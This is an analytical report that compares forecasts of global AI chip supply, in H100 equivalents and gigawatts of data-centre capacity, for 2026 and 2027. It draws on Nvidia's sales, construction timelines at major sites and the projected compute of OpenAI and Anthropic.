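Nvidia's GB200 racks overheated in early 2025, but deployment of the next generation, Rubin, has gone better so far. Nvidia says its largest customers took about one month to bring Rubin systems into production, half the time they needed for the first Grace Blackwell systems. Observer's *Even Nvidia’s Rivals Are Buying Jensen Huang’s Rubin Chips* (2026) reports that Rubin racks are running at Google Cloud, Microsoft Azure and Oracle Cloud. AMD's first competing Helios racks are running workloads for OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle.

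Smaller components could still cause delays. Coherent, which makes lasers and optical parts for data-centre networks, has sold nearly all of its 2027 output, and its customers are now booking 2028. Nvidia has signed long-term agreements to help suppliers expand production of substrates, which form the base of each chip package.

### A formula for growth

Dean combines these limits in a simple formula:

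growth in H100e made = growth in chip area made × growth in speed per unit of area

He expected packaging and memory to limit growth in chip area to 1.65-fold a year. He assumed that speed per unit of area would keep growing 1.35-fold a year, the historical trend Epoch AI had measured. Multiplying the two gives 2.23, which he rounded to 2.25. The table shows his forecast year by year, with area counted in H100-sized chips.

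| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip area made | 3 million | 5.5 million | 9 million | 16 million | 25 million |
| Speed per unit of area (H100 = 1) | 0.66 | 0.90 | 1.22 | 1.64 | 2.40 |
| H100e made | 2 million | 5 million | 11 million | 25 million | 60 million |
| World stock at year end (H100e) | 4 million | 8.5 million | 18 million | 40 million | 100 million |
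| Spending on AI data centres | $110 billion | $270 billion | $400 billion | $600 billion | $1 trillion |

For 2027, for example, 25 million H100-sized chips with 2.4 times the H100's speed per unit of area equal 60 million H100e. The existing trend implied a factor of 2.2, but Dean raised it to 2.4 because he expected AI companies to automate some chip design and produce many specialised inference chips.

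Dean checked the trend of 1.35-fold annual growth against Nvidia's plans. He expected Rubin to have six times the H100's 16-bit speed on 2.4 times the area, or 2.5 times the speed per unit of area, which is almost what three years of growth at that rate would give. But according to Nvidia's specification, Rubin has only about four times the H100's speed at 16 bits and nearly nine times at 8 bits. If Dean was right about the area, speed per unit of area rose 1.7-fold at 16 bits and 3.7-fold at 8 bits.

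This can change the 2027 total considerably. If half of the 60 million H100e in Dean's forecast for that year are Rubin chips counted at 8 bits, they represent about 3.4 million GPUs. Counted at 16 bits, the same GPUs come to 14 million H100e instead of 30 million, and the world stock at the end of the year falls from 100 million H100e to 84 million.

### How the forecast has done so far

Dean's figure of 18 million for the end of 2025 is 10% below Epoch AI's later estimate of about 20 million sold, but two errors partly cancelled out. He started from 8.5 million at the end of 2024, while Epoch AI's figures imply a little under 7 million, and he forecast 2.1-fold growth for 2025, when the stock tripled. If growth stays well above his rate, the stock will pass his forecast of 40 million before the end of 2026.

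Dean's figure of $600 billion for total spending in 2026 looks too low. Nvidia's data-centre revenue for the year will be roughly $390 billion, if the first quarter was about a sixth smaller than the second and the last quarter meets the company's guidance. Dean estimated the share of each large company's 2025 spending that would go to AI servers, and his highest estimate was 70%, for Microsoft. At that share, Nvidia's sales alone imply about $560 billion of total spending. That excludes Google's TPUs, Amazon's Trainium chips, AMD's GPUs and the buildings that house them, so the real total is very probably above $600 billion.

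Dean was furthest off on power. He expected AI data centres to need 15 GW at the end of 2025, while the Europe 2031 forecast puts their capacity at about 30 GW at almost the same date. A rough check supports the higher figure. OpenAI's fleet has 917 H100e per megawatt of IT power. At that rate, 20 million H100e need about 22 GW of IT power, or 28 GW of facility power at the typical facility-to-IT ratio of 1.3. Dean had assumed 750 watts of facility power per H100e, about half of what these numbers imply.

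### What chipmakers have sold and expect to sell

Nvidia had made about two-thirds of the H100e sold by the end of 2025, so its results are the best current evidence on supply. Its fiscal years end in late January, so fiscal 2027 nearly matches calendar 2026. For the quarter that ended on October 25, 2026, Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion, up 103% from a year earlier. Data centres accounted for $107.6 billion of this, up 110%.

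The hyperscalers accounted for $60.1 billion of that data-centre total, 71% more than a year earlier, according to Tom's Hardware. Smaller AI cloud companies, industrial firms and other businesses spent $47.5 billion, almost three times as much as before. Rubin chips brought in nearly $20 billion in their first quarter of production shipments, just under a fifth of data-centre revenue. Most of the chips Nvidia delivered in 2026 were therefore still Blackwells.

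Nvidia expects revenue of about $130 billion, plus or minus 3%, for the quarter ending in January 2027. The quarter is a week longer than usual, and the forecast excludes any sales of data-centre computing chips to China. NDTV Profit's *'Momentum Is Real'* reports that Kress expects growth of about 75% in fiscal 2028. In August she expected 70%, from a lower starting point.

A rough estimate of Nvidia's sales in fiscal 2027 is around $420 billion, with about $80 billion in the first quarter and $342 billion, including the guidance, in the last three. Growth of 75% would take sales to about $740 billion in fiscal 2028.

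Nvidia has already arranged much of the supply for this. Its commitments to buy parts and reserve capacity rose from $119 billion in the spring to $279 billion in the summer and $390 billion in the autumn, mainly because of multiyear memory contracts. It expects $203 billion of these commitments to fall in fiscal 2028. Sales of $740 billion that year would cost Nvidia nearly the same amount to produce, about $200 billion, at the 72–73% gross margin Kress forecasts. The comparison is imprecise because Nvidia buys parts months before it sells the finished systems, but it suggests that Nvidia is planning production for 75% growth.

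There is less evidence on the other third of the market. Alphabet says sales of TPU systems contributed to Google Cloud's 103% revenue growth in the third quarter of 2026, but the number of chips can't be worked out from that figure. Google and Amazon also install many of their chips in their own data centres rather than selling them. AMD expects its revenue to grow by more than 80% in 2027, slightly faster than Nvidia's, and its chief executive, Lisa Su, says demand for its chips also exceeds supply.

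### The world stock at the end of 2026 and 2027

Epoch AI's figures imply that companies bought about 13.3 million H100e in 2025. Nvidia's revenue has roughly doubled in a year. If other chipmakers grew as fast and a dollar bought as much computing speed as before, companies bought about 27 million H100e in 2026. At 75% growth, they will buy 47 million in 2027.

A dollar may buy more speed than that. Dean expected the cost of an H100e to fall from $25,000 in 2025 to $20,000 in 2026 and $15,000 in 2027. The table compares forecasts with and without this fall in cost. It also shows the totals if Epoch AI's figure of 20 million doubles or triples each year. All rows except Dean's are calculated.

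| Basis of forecast | End of 2026 (H100e) | End of 2027 (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| Dean, April 2025 | 40 million | 100 million |
| 20 million, doubling each year | 40 million | 80 million |
| 20 million, tripling each year | 60 million | 180 million |
| 20 million, at Europe 2031's current growth rate | 44 million | below 97 million |
| Nvidia's sales growth, constant cost per H100e | 47 million | 93 million |
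| Nvidia's sales growth, cost falling as Dean expected | 53 million | 131 million |

In the Europe 2031 forecast, annual compute growth has slowed from a historical 3.4-fold to around 2.2-fold and will slow to 1.25-fold by 2031. Applying the 2.2-fold rate for two years therefore gives an upper bound for 2027. However, the forecast measures compute in gigawatts, and newer chips do more per watt, so its rate may understate growth in H100e.

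Constant cost is probably closer to the truth for 2026, because Nvidia had already made most of its move from Hopper to Blackwell by the start of the year. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reports that Nvidia's B300, a later Blackwell chip, then brought in the majority of the company's AI revenue, while the H100 brought in less than a tenth. Rubin arrived too late to change the year's average much.

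In 2027 Rubin should lower the cost of an H100e, at least at 8 bits. If that cost stays constant in 2026 and falls by Dean's figure in 2027, there would be about 47 million H100e at the end of 2026 and 109 million at the end of 2027. Higher prices could reduce the 2027 number. MarketBeat's *NVIDIA Says AI Demand Still Outstrips Supply Despite Export Controls* reports that Nvidia has passed part of its suppliers' cost increases on to Rubin's buyers.

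Tripling in both years looks infeasible. To get from 60 million to 180 million H100e in 2027, companies would have to buy 120 million, nearly twice the combined estimate. These totals are for chips sold, so fewer will be running at the end of each year.

### Whether chips or data centres will be scarcer in 2027

*Datacenters 2027* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Patel, SemiAnalysis, October 2026) forecasts that the world will add more than 50 GW of data-centre capacity in 2027. It says that with so much space and power available, memory and logic (the processors themselves) could become the main constraint in 2027 and 2028. The capacity forecast is disputed. The investor Brad Gerstner thought that only about 25 GW would be built.

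Whether they are right depends on how quickly new capacity is built and how quickly Rubin replaces Blackwell. If half of the new capacity goes to GB200s and half to Rubins, at the densities Epoch AI and Nvidia give, Gerstner's 25 GW could house about 56 million H100e and SemiAnalysis's 50 GW about 111 million. Under the combined estimate above, companies would buy 62 million H100e in 2027. Chips and data centres would therefore be roughly in balance at Gerstner's pace, while at SemiAnalysis's pace there would be far more room than chips. Ordinary data centres will take some of the capacity, leaving less room for AI chips than these figures suggest.

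Nvidia's statements fit the view that chips will be scarcer. EconoTimes' *NVIDIA Expects 70% Fiscal 2028 Revenue Growth as Supply Limits Persist* (2026) reports that in August 2026 Kress already expected supply to remain a bottleneck through at least fiscal 2028. According to MarketBeat, UBS analyst Timothy Arcuri later recalled Nvidia once estimating that its growth would be roughly 100% without supply limits. The company's representative, apparently Kress, would not update that number, but she said that demand was still well above the supply on which the 75% plan was based and that data-centre capacity for 2027 was largely in line with plans. If 100% is still right, the shortage will cost Nvidia about $100 billion in sales. Nvidia has good reason to blame supply, because it wants investors to believe in its growth, but its expensive memory contracts are evidence that it believes supply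 is short.

Memory will most likely limit AI chip production in 2027, because it was already short in 2026 and no large new supply will arrive in time. Logic wafers could also be a limit, but this is less certain. Dean expected a wafer shortage slightly later than 2027, but AI companies bought more chips in 2025 than he had forecast, which is consistent with an earlier shortage.

### Altman's warning about overlapping orders

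At an event held by the news organisation Semafor on November 16, 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, gave a reason to doubt the chipmakers' plans. He said that many companies now make AI chips and expect to sell most of them to OpenAI, Anthropic and a few others. Duprey quotes him as saying that the chipmakers are all talking to the same suppliers, "assuming that we're going to buy all of their chips".

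According to 格隆汇's *奥特曼：芯片厂商在高估OpenAI需求* (2026), a Chinese financial news report, Altman said that the industry had essentially one chip supplier for a long time, and anyone planning wafer capacity could ask companies like OpenAI how much they expected to need. With several suppliers, the same demand can be counted more than once. If OpenAI wants chips for 10 GW and three chipmakers each expect to win the whole order, TSMC and the memory makers will hear of 30 GW of demand.

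Altman expects the need for computing to keep growing and doubts only whether supply and demand will match over shorter periods. Some weeks earlier, he had called the world's memory supply "very supply constrained", according to The Indian Express' *‘Terrible’ to have RAM sitting in PCs*. OpenAI buys chips, so it would benefit if suppliers competed harder for its orders.

Rental prices suggest that the present shortage is real, since double-counted forecasts would not make customers pay more for chips they were already using. On Nvidia's November earnings call, Kress said customers renewing multiyear rentals of old Hopper chips had agreed to pay up to twice their original rate. Rents for the B300 had risen more than 60% since its introduction.

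While factories run at full capacity, overlapping forecasts add to the order backlog but don't change how many chips are made. They have more effect on how much new capacity suppliers build. Suppliers may build too much if they believe the inflated total, leading to a glut after 2027, or too little if they distrust it. That distrust is one reason the memory makers are expanding in stages.

The 2027 total could be lower if buyers cancel or delay orders. Nvidia has firm contracts with its suppliers, but some of its customers depend on its money. It expects AI laboratories backed by its balance sheet to provide roughly a quarter of its business next year, or about $185 billion on the estimate above. These laboratories would need continued financing to take delivery. If they could not get it, other buyers might take the chips, as long as demand still exceeded supply.

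## How fast data centres and clusters can be brought into service

On the estimates above, companies will buy about 62 million H100e in 2027. Those chips add to a developer's usable stock only once they are running in a data centre. Epoch AI estimates that buying up to $1 billion of GPUs takes about half a year. Building a $3 billion data centre takes one to two years, and building a very large one, or the power plant for it, takes two to three. Most of the data centre capacity that will open by the end of 2027 must therefore already be under construction. Satellites can photograph these sites, but forecasters still disagree by a factor of two about how much capacity there will be.

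### From an empty site to a working cluster

A builder first needs land, permits and a source of power. To get grid power, it applies to the local utility, which studies the extra load, plans transmission upgrades, buys equipment and builds a substation. In 2022 this took 12 to 18 months in the United States. The average is now four years, according to figures from the property firm JLL in Electrical Contractor, a trade magazine. The wait has reached seven to ten years in several metropolitan areas, according to *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* (Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros, SemiAnalysis, 2026).

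The building goes up much faster. The shell takes 18 to 24 months in most American markets, according to Electrical Contractor. Sightline Climate, a market intelligence firm, puts typical construction at 12 to 18 months in a statement published by Utility Dive (2026). SynMax, which sells satellite data, finds that the median build now takes five months less than older planning models assume. It also finds that very large campuses are no slower to build than mid-sized ones, partly because their builders use prefabricated power units and concrete.

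Most transformers and switchgear, which bring high-voltage power down to a usable level and distribute it, take more than a year to arrive. Knuhtsen and colleagues report that one small transformer part, the tap-changer bushing, now takes three to five years, which delays the whole transformer. Several large manufacturers have already sold the next three to four years of output from their main product lines. Experienced builders therefore order this equipment while they are still planning the site, and pay in advance to keep their place in the queue. A newcomer that decides to build in December 2026 will struggle to get new equipment by the end of 2027.

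Once the roof is on, crews install cooling, power equipment, racks and network cables, and then test everything together. Epoch AI allows 150 days from a finished roof to first operation, or longer if satellite images show that cooling or power equipment is still missing.

This last stage often takes longer than inexperienced builders expect. In March 2025 the developer DataOne planned to deliver the first 50 MW of a New Jersey site for the cloud company Nebius within four months. The shell went up quickly, but late deliveries added two months, and in mid-December workers were still installing the cooling for the second 25 MW. Knuhtsen and colleagues estimate that the 50 MW took 10 to 11 months, which they still consider very fast for the industry.

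Many of these stages can run in parallel. The utility can build its substation while the shell goes up, and the company can install chips in one hall while crews fit out the next. The wait for grid power usually determines the opening date, because it is longer than all the construction work. Companies that want to open sooner generate their own power, at least at first.

### Colossus, Abilene and Project Rainier

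The table gives cumulative figures for three of the largest AI sites in the United States, showing how long each phase took. The November 2026 power figures come from Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). The earlier ones are calculated from chip counts and Epoch AI's estimates of power per chip.

| Site and date | Chips | IT power (MW) | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
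| Colossus 1, September 2024 | 100,000 H100s | 145 | 100,000 |
| Colossus 1, February 2025 | 200,000 Hoppers | 291 | 200,000 |
| Colossus 1, September 2025 | 200,000 Hoppers, 30,000 Blackwells | 353 | 276,000 |
| Colossus 2, October 2025 | 110,000 Blackwells | 230 | 278,000 |
| Colossus 2, April 2026 | 220,000 Blackwells | 474 | 556,000 |
| Colossus 2, November 2026 | about 440,000 Blackwells | 946 | about 1.1 million |
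| Abilene, April 2026 | 200,000 Blackwells | 418 | 500,000 |
| Abilene, November 2026 | about 400,000 Blackwells | 824 | about 1 million |
| Rainier (Indiana), December 2025 | 700,000 Trainium2s | 610 | 470,000 |
| Rainier (Indiana), November 2026 | unknown | 1,037 | about 780,000 if all Trainium2 |

**Colossus.** xAI, now SpaceXAI, built the first 100,000-GPU phase of Colossus 1 in Memphis in 122 days by converting an existing warehouse. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* notes that xAI had been told to expect two years. The second 100,000 GPUs were running by about February 2025.

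*xAI's Colossus 2* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou, 2025) reports that on March 7, 2025, xAI bought another Memphis warehouse for its next site, Colossus 2. The purchase included about a million square feet of floor space and 100 adjacent acres. xAI had installed some racks by July, and satellite images from August 22 show 119 chillers, enough to cool about 200 MW. Epoch AI estimates that the first 110,000 GPUs were online by October, seven months after the purchase, and the next 110,000 by April 2026. Its later estimate of 1.4 million H100e for both Colossus sites implies about 1.1 million at Colossus 2.

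**Abilene.** Crusoe, an AI infrastructure company, began building OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, in the second quarter of 2024. The site is the flagship of Stargate, a $500 billion data-centre programme that OpenAI runs with Oracle and SoftBank. It has eight buildings, and Crusoe has said each holds 50,000 Blackwell GPUs. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues say Abilene needed 15 months to reach the stage that Colossus 2 reached in six months.

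Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) reports that four of the eight buildings were running in April 2026. At 2,090 watts per GPU, eight full buildings would need 836 MW of IT power, so the November figure of 824 MW suggests the whole site was running by then. Crusoe planned to finish in two years and took at most two and a half. OpenAI had planned to expand the site to 2.1 GW but moved that capacity elsewhere, and Microsoft has taken the adjoining 900 MW project.

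**Project Rainier**, Amazon's campus in New Carlisle, Indiana, had over 600 MW of IT power in late 2025. It added around 200,000 H100e in the first half of 2026 and passed 1,000 MW by November. Epoch AI expects it to reach 1,925 MW in 2028. Rainier has the most power of the three sites but probably the least computing speed, because its Trainium2 chips do less arithmetic per watt than Blackwell chips.

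Its lead in power is also uncertain. Epoch AI says about 80% of its power estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, and standard Amazon buildings have no obvious outdoor cooling equipment to count. Company statements about chip numbers provide a better check for Colossus and Abilene.

The largest AI site grew from 100,000 to about 1.1 million H100e in roughly two years. Even if that growth took the full 26 months to November 2026, the site doubled in size every seven and a half months. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the performance of leading systems doubled every nine months between 2019 and 2025.

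### Why a gigawatt takes longer than 122 days

The first phase of Colossus 1 needed about 145 MW of IT power and took 122 days, or 1.2 MW a day. At that pace, a gigawatt would take 840 days, or 2.3 years. Colossus 2 was faster, with 946 MW in at most 609 days, or about 1.6 MW a day. Colossus 1 therefore set its record more because its first phase was small than because it was built at an unusual rate.

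xAI also skipped two slow stages. It bought buildings that were already standing, and it used gas turbines instead of waiting for all its power to come from the grid. Around 240 MW of turbines served Colossus 1. When residents of Memphis objected, xAI put the generators for Colossus 2 across the state border in Southaven, Mississippi, on the site of a former power plant. Mississippi regulators let it run turbines there for up to 12 months without a permit.

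A company that wants several gigawatts will soon run out of turbines to rent. Solaris, xAI's main supplier, owned 600 MW of turbines in 2025, and about 400 MW of that already served xAI. It expected to have just over 1.1 GW running for xAI by the second quarter of 2027, two years after the Colossus 2 project began.

A larger site also needs far more workers. Abilene had around 3,000 on site in July 2025, and Knuhtsen and colleagues report that builders there pay inflated wages and provide housing. Factory-made modules reduce skilled work on site, but builders still have to assemble, connect and test them.

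### Gas, pipelines and local opposition

Gas generation has become a common way to avoid waiting for a grid connection. At least three of the seven Stargate sites will use it. Anthropic will get about 2.5 GW of its contracted power from gas plants at its data centres, according to Better Data Center Project's *How AI is powered* (2026). This campaign group also counts 177 GW of gas capacity planned for data centres alone. Very little of that can be running by the end of 2027, because new turbines take several years to arrive. Some data centres can instead get a grid connection sooner by agreeing to cut their demand at peak times, for perhaps 1–5% of the year.

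On-site gas power can cause its own delays, as at a Stargate site in Doña Ana County, New Mexico. Stricter rules apply to plants that emit 250 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, and the developers applied for two separate gas plants, each with a limit just below that level. State officials calculated that the plants could emit up to 521 and 388 tons a year. In April 2026 Oracle withdrew the applications and proposed much cleaner fuel cells.

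The fuel cells need gas, and the pipeline to supply it has not been built. New Mexico's land office refused to let it cross state land, and in May federal regulators opened a full review that requires a study of other routes. Oracle told investors in June that it would deliver the site in the first half of 2027. Knuhtsen and colleagues expect no power there before 2029, while Epoch AI's November list still gives 2028 as the completion date.

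Local residents contributed to this delay, and the state's environment department cited about 7,155 public comments when it postponed its decision. Knuhtsen and colleagues think opposition rarely stops a project that already has money, land and equipment, but can delay it by months. Opposition more often ends projects that are still only plans. Developers often withdraw before a public vote and try again somewhere with less opposition.

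By April 2026 legislators in at least 12 states had proposed moratoriums on new data centres. At least four Indiana counties had adopted one, but those four had no data centres. Maine's governor vetoed what would have been the first statewide ban, and the state had less than 5 MW of capacity planned. Knuhtsen and colleagues therefore do not consider moratoriums a threat to capacity due in 2026. Their argument is weaker for later years, because a moratorium mainly blocks sites that would open in 2028 or later.

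In Texas the main obstacle is the queue for grid connections. By April 2026 the state's grid operator, ERCOT, was assessing requests for more than 410 GW of new large loads, over 87% of them from data centres. The record demand on the Texas grid is about 85 GW. Knuhtsen and colleagues think 311 GW of the data-centre requests are for projects that nobody will build. A state law, Senate Bill 6, now requires applicants to prove that they control the land, pay at least $100,000 for a study and accept cuts in their supply when the grid is short of power. Speculative applications have slowed since then, which should help serious projects, but each of these still has to wait for its own study.

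### Smaller sites for immediate demand

While gigawatt projects are still under construction, OpenAI and Anthropic are looking for data centres of only 20 to 30 MW, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic scramble for smaller data centers* (Uko, 2026). If all of that power went to computing equipment, a site of this size using GB200s would hold about 10,000 to 14,000 GPUs, or 24,000 to 36,000 H100e.

A 25 MW site is small for training. xAI trained Grok 4, a 2025 model, on the equivalent of about 100,000 H100s, and the chips in a training run have to exchange results constantly. Inference is much easier to divide between sites, because separate racks can answer separate users. Distance hardly matters for inference either, since a signal takes about 12.5 milliseconds to travel from Texas to New York, while a model may need ten seconds to write a long answer. Small sites can therefore ease a shortage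 of chips for serving customers and free space at large sites for training. But it would take about 40 sites of 25 MW to match one gigawatt campus.

### From delivery to first use

Even when a building is ready, chips are not put to use as soon as they are sold. Epoch AI estimates a lag of half a quarter to two quarters, with a central value of one quarter. CoreWeave cut installation time from about three months to weeks, but installation is only part of that lag.

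The table applies Epoch AI's range to the combined estimate of world sales from the previous section, which was 47 million H100e by the end of 2026 and 109 million by the end of 2027. It assumes that sales grow smoothly through each year.

| Deployment lag | Running at end of 2026 (H100e) | Running at end of 2027 (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| Half a quarter | 42 million | 98 million |
| One quarter | 38 million | 88 million |
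| Two quarters | 31 million | 72 million |

The lag could thus change the usable world stock at the end of 2027 by 26 million H100e, more than all the chips sold by the end of 2025. Epoch AI says there is little direct evidence on how long the lag is. It could grow if too few buildings were ready, though probably not for long. Companies may stockpile chips for a while to secure their supply, but they lose money on hardware they can't switch on and will eventually order less. Nvidia's continued growth therefore suggests that no severe shortage of data centres has held back its customers recently. That growth is weaker evidence about 2027, when Nvidia plans to sell far more.

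### Were half of the 2026 sites delayed or cancelled?

In spring 2026 many news outlets reported that about half of the American data centres due that year faced delay or cancellation. The figures came from Sightline Climate, which had found that at least 16 GW of capacity was due to open worldwide in 2026, across about 140 projects. Only about 5 GW of it was under construction, and the other 11 GW had only been announced. Sightline concluded that 30–50% of the capacity planned for 2026 was unlikely to open that year.

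Bloomberg then applied Sightline's data to the United States, where about 12 GW was due and 5 GW was under construction. Other outlets simplified this further. TechRadar's *If one piece of your supply chain is delayed* reported in its headline that nearly half of the sites were cancelled or delayed. Tangermann, in *OpenAI's Latest Thing It's Bragging About Is Actually Kind of Sad*, wrote that shortages of electrical parts had slowed the boom "to a trickle". But Sightline's analyst had told Axios, in *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026), that a record of nearly 6 GW opened in 2025 and that 2026 was on track to beat it.

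Knuhtsen and colleagues replied in June that the claim undercounted real projects and included too many speculative ones. Their satellite images showed more than 5 GW under construction by the two largest hyperscalers alone. Many of the missing sites had never had a realistic chance of opening in 2026. For example, Energy Abundance had announced a 5 GW campus, with 300 MW due in 2026, but its website had little more than a contact button and satellite images showed no work. SemiAnalysis expects such projects to open in 2028 or later. Over six months, it had changed its forecast for the end of 2026 by about 1% for sites that North American hyperscalers build themselves, and by less than 5% for sites that they and others rent.

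A stable forecast can still be wrong, and SemiAnalysis has a commercial interest in this argument because it sells the forecasts to investors, hyperscalers and chip makers, and promotes them throughout its article. It also presents its forecast of 1.7 GW for CoreWeave at the end of 2026 as a success, although in June this matched only CoreWeave's own guidance.

Chip sales provide a more independent check, and they support SemiAnalysis's claim that Sightline undercounts new capacity. The 13.3 million H100e that companies bought in 2025 would need about 11 GW of IT power even if every chip were as efficient as a GB200, while Sightline counted nearly 6 GW of new capacity that year. Some chips were still waiting for installation and others went into older buildings, but the gap is large. Sightline's survey leaves out part of the market because it covers only sites above 50 MW that companies have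 announced since 2024.

Projects often run late, as Sightline says. Latitude Media reports that, by its count, 26% of the 110 projects due in 2025 ran over into 2026.

### How much capacity will open in 2027

The same disagreement now concerns 2027. In October, Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues forecast more than 50 GW for that year, which would be about as much as the whole world had built up to 2024. They base the forecast on satellite images, construction starts and slightly under $1 trillion of binding leases signed since January. Just 40 campuses, totalling more than 24 GW, were in an advanced stage of construction. Most were more than half finished and already had their outdoor cooling and electrical equipment.

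Gerstner, who runs the investment firm Altimeter, was responding to an earlier SemiAnalysis figure of 43 GW, and he described his 25 GW figure as a hunch. His figure would be right if those 40 campuses opened on time and almost nothing else did, or if many of them were delayed and smaller sites made up the difference. Other forecasts are also well below SemiAnalysis's. In April, TechInsights' *Made in China, Fueled by the Gulf* (2026) forecast just over 100 GW in five years, or about 20 GW a year.

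Sightline's count for 2027 is even lower. CleanTechnica's *Good News* (2026) reported Sightline's finding, also from April, that only 6.3 GW of the 21.5 GW announced for 2027 was under construction. This is hard to reconcile with SemiAnalysis's 40 campuses. A site that takes 12 to 18 months to build and is more than half finished in October was probably under construction by April. The two counts may cover different areas, but Sightline very likely missed many sites, as it seems to have done for 2025.

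A figure from the consultancy Wood Mackenzie that is often cited in pessimistic accounts fits SemiAnalysis's forecast quite well. Fortune (2026) reports that only a third of the 241 GW in the data-centre pipeline at the end of 2025 was under active development, and that many of the other projects will never be built. That third is about 80 GW, more than the 60 GW that SemiAnalysis said was under construction in October.

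Growth in chip sales also makes 25 GW of new capacity in 2027 look too low. The roughly 27 million H100e that companies bought in 2026 need about 22 GW of IT power at the GB200's efficiency. If only 25 GW opened in 2027 for all kinds of computing, construction would hardly have grown while Nvidia was preparing for 75% higher sales.

A forecast of more than 50 GW, on the other hand, leaves little room for delays. Even careful forecasts for single sites can be too early. In late 2025 Epoch AI forecast that Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin would be fully operational by September 2027, and it now expects completion in the second quarter of 2028. If a quarter of the capacity in SemiAnalysis's forecast slipped into 2028, which is about the share of projects that ran late in 2025, some 37 GW would still open in 2027. SemiAnalysis says it has already allowed for delays, so 37 GW may be too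 low. A total between 35 and 50 GW seems more likely than either rival figure.

Part of that capacity will hold ordinary servers. SemiAnalysis' *Datacenter Industry Model* focuses on demand from AI chips but counts IT power at all the hyperscale and rented data centres it tracks. With the chip mix assumed earlier, the year's AI chips need about 28 GW, so even a total of 35 GW would leave about 7 GW for other computing.

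## Projected chip stocks of OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI and Anthropic own almost no chips, so their future stocks depend on how much capacity other companies build and rent to them. At the end of 2025, OpenAI had 1.9 GW and Anthropic about 1.4 GW. Under the forecasts below, they will together add roughly 11 or 12 GW in 2027. That would be between a fifth and a third of the 35 to 50 GW that builders will probably open that year.

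### Forecasts in gigawatts

OpenAI internally expects to have "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027, and Epoch AI uses 12 GW as an example. Going from 1.9 to 12 GW in two years would require 2.5-fold growth a year, compared with about 3-fold in 2024 and 2025. At that pace, OpenAI would have about 4.8 GW at the end of 2026. The third parties that Epoch AI cited in May gave slightly higher estimates of 5 to 6 GW each for OpenAI and Anthropic.

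Newer figures for Anthropic disagree. In November 2026, The Indian Express' *Anthropic is racing to obtain the AI boom’s most vital resource* cited two people who knew the company's plans as saying that it would have more than 3.5 GW in 2026 and wanted to double that in 2027. A month earlier, the newsletter writer Parekh (2026), in *AI*, gave 5 GW for 2026, 9.5 GW for 2027 and over 15 GW for 2028. Tangermann reports that OpenAI's April memo to investors put Anthropic at 7 to 8 GW by the end of 2027.

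The AI 2027 forecast is the oldest of these and the only one stated in chips. Dean expected the leading company, which he assumed for illustration would be OpenAI, to have 15 to 20 million H100e in December 2027, drawing about 10 GW. In his model, the world's stock grows 2.25-fold a year and the leader's share grows 1.5-fold, so the leader's stock grows 3.4-fold. That share reaches 15–20%, up from 5–10% in early 2025. OpenAI's stock has so far stayed close to this projection. Dean estimated that OpenAI had 460,000 H100e at the end of 2024, which would grow to 1.56 million by the end of 2025 at his rate. Epoch AI estimates that it had 1.74 million by then.

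| End of | Company | Forecast | Origin of the forecast | Published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | OpenAI and Anthropic | 5–6 GW each | third parties, cited by Epoch AI | May 2026 |
| 2026 | Anthropic | 5 GW | Parekh | October 2026 |
| 2026 | Anthropic | more than 3.5 GW | people who know its plans, in The Indian Express | November 2026 |
| 2027 | OpenAI | "low double-digit" GW | OpenAI, cited by Epoch AI | May 2026 |
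| 2027 | Anthropic | 7–8 GW | OpenAI, cited by Tangermann | April 2026 |
| 2027 | Anthropic | 9.5 GW | Parekh | October 2026 |
| 2027 | Anthropic | more than 7 GW | people who know its plans, in The Indian Express | November 2026 |
| 2027 | Leading company | 15–20 million H100e, about 10 GW | Dean | April 2025 |

Part of the gap between 3.5 and 5 GW may come from whether forecasters include the chips that cloud companies use to run Claude for their own customers. But Epoch AI estimated in May that including them raises Anthropic's total by roughly 25%, which would bring 3.5 GW to only about 4.4 GW. The November figure for 2026 deserves more weight because it came from people who knew the plans, with only weeks of the year left. The November figure for 2027 is a target rather than a prediction, though it agrees with OpenAI's estimate.

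### How many chips the power would run

Suppose OpenAI does reach 12 GW of IT power. It would then have added 10.1 GW to the 1.9 GW it had at the end of 2025, which ran about 1.74 million H100e. If GB200s filled all the new capacity:

10,100 MW × 1,211 H100e per megawatt = 12.2 million H100e

12.2 million + 1.74 million = about 14 million H100e

The table repeats this calculation for other chips, using Epoch AI's density for Google's recent TPUs and Nvidia's for Rubin.

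| Chips in the added 10.1 GW | H100e per megawatt | OpenAI's stock at 12 GW (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| Google's recent TPUs | 1,009 | 12 million |
| GB200 | 1,211 | 14 million |
| Rubin, counted at 16 bits | 1,616 | 18 million |
| Rubin, counted at 8 bits | 3,500 | 37 million |

The same 12 GW could therefore hold anywhere from 12 to 37 million H100e. OpenAI can't reach the top figure because it installed much of its 2026 capacity before Rubin began shipping in volume. A more realistic assumption is that the 2.9 GW OpenAI added in 2026 uses GB200s, and the 7.2 GW it adds in 2027 is split equally between GB200s and Rubins. That mix gives about 22 million H100e at 8 bits and 15 million at 16 bits. OpenAI has also arranged to use AMD's GPUs and custom chips from Broadcom, which would change the average H100e per gigawatt.

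If OpenAI meant facility power, the typical facility-to-IT ratio of 1.3 leaves 9.2 GW of the 12 GW for computing equipment. The GB200 estimate then falls from 14 million H100e to under 11 million.

Anthropic's fleet is harder to convert to H100e because it mixes Trainium chips, TPUs and Nvidia GPUs, and will soon include AMD GPUs. Recent TPUs are a reasonable middle value because they do more arithmetic per megawatt than Trainium2 and less than the GB200. If everything Anthropic has added since 2025 does as much per megawatt as these TPUs, 3.5 GW comes to 3.3 million H100e and 7 GW to 6.8 million. Each gigawatt of Rubins instead of TPUs would add 2.5 million H100e at 8-bit precision.

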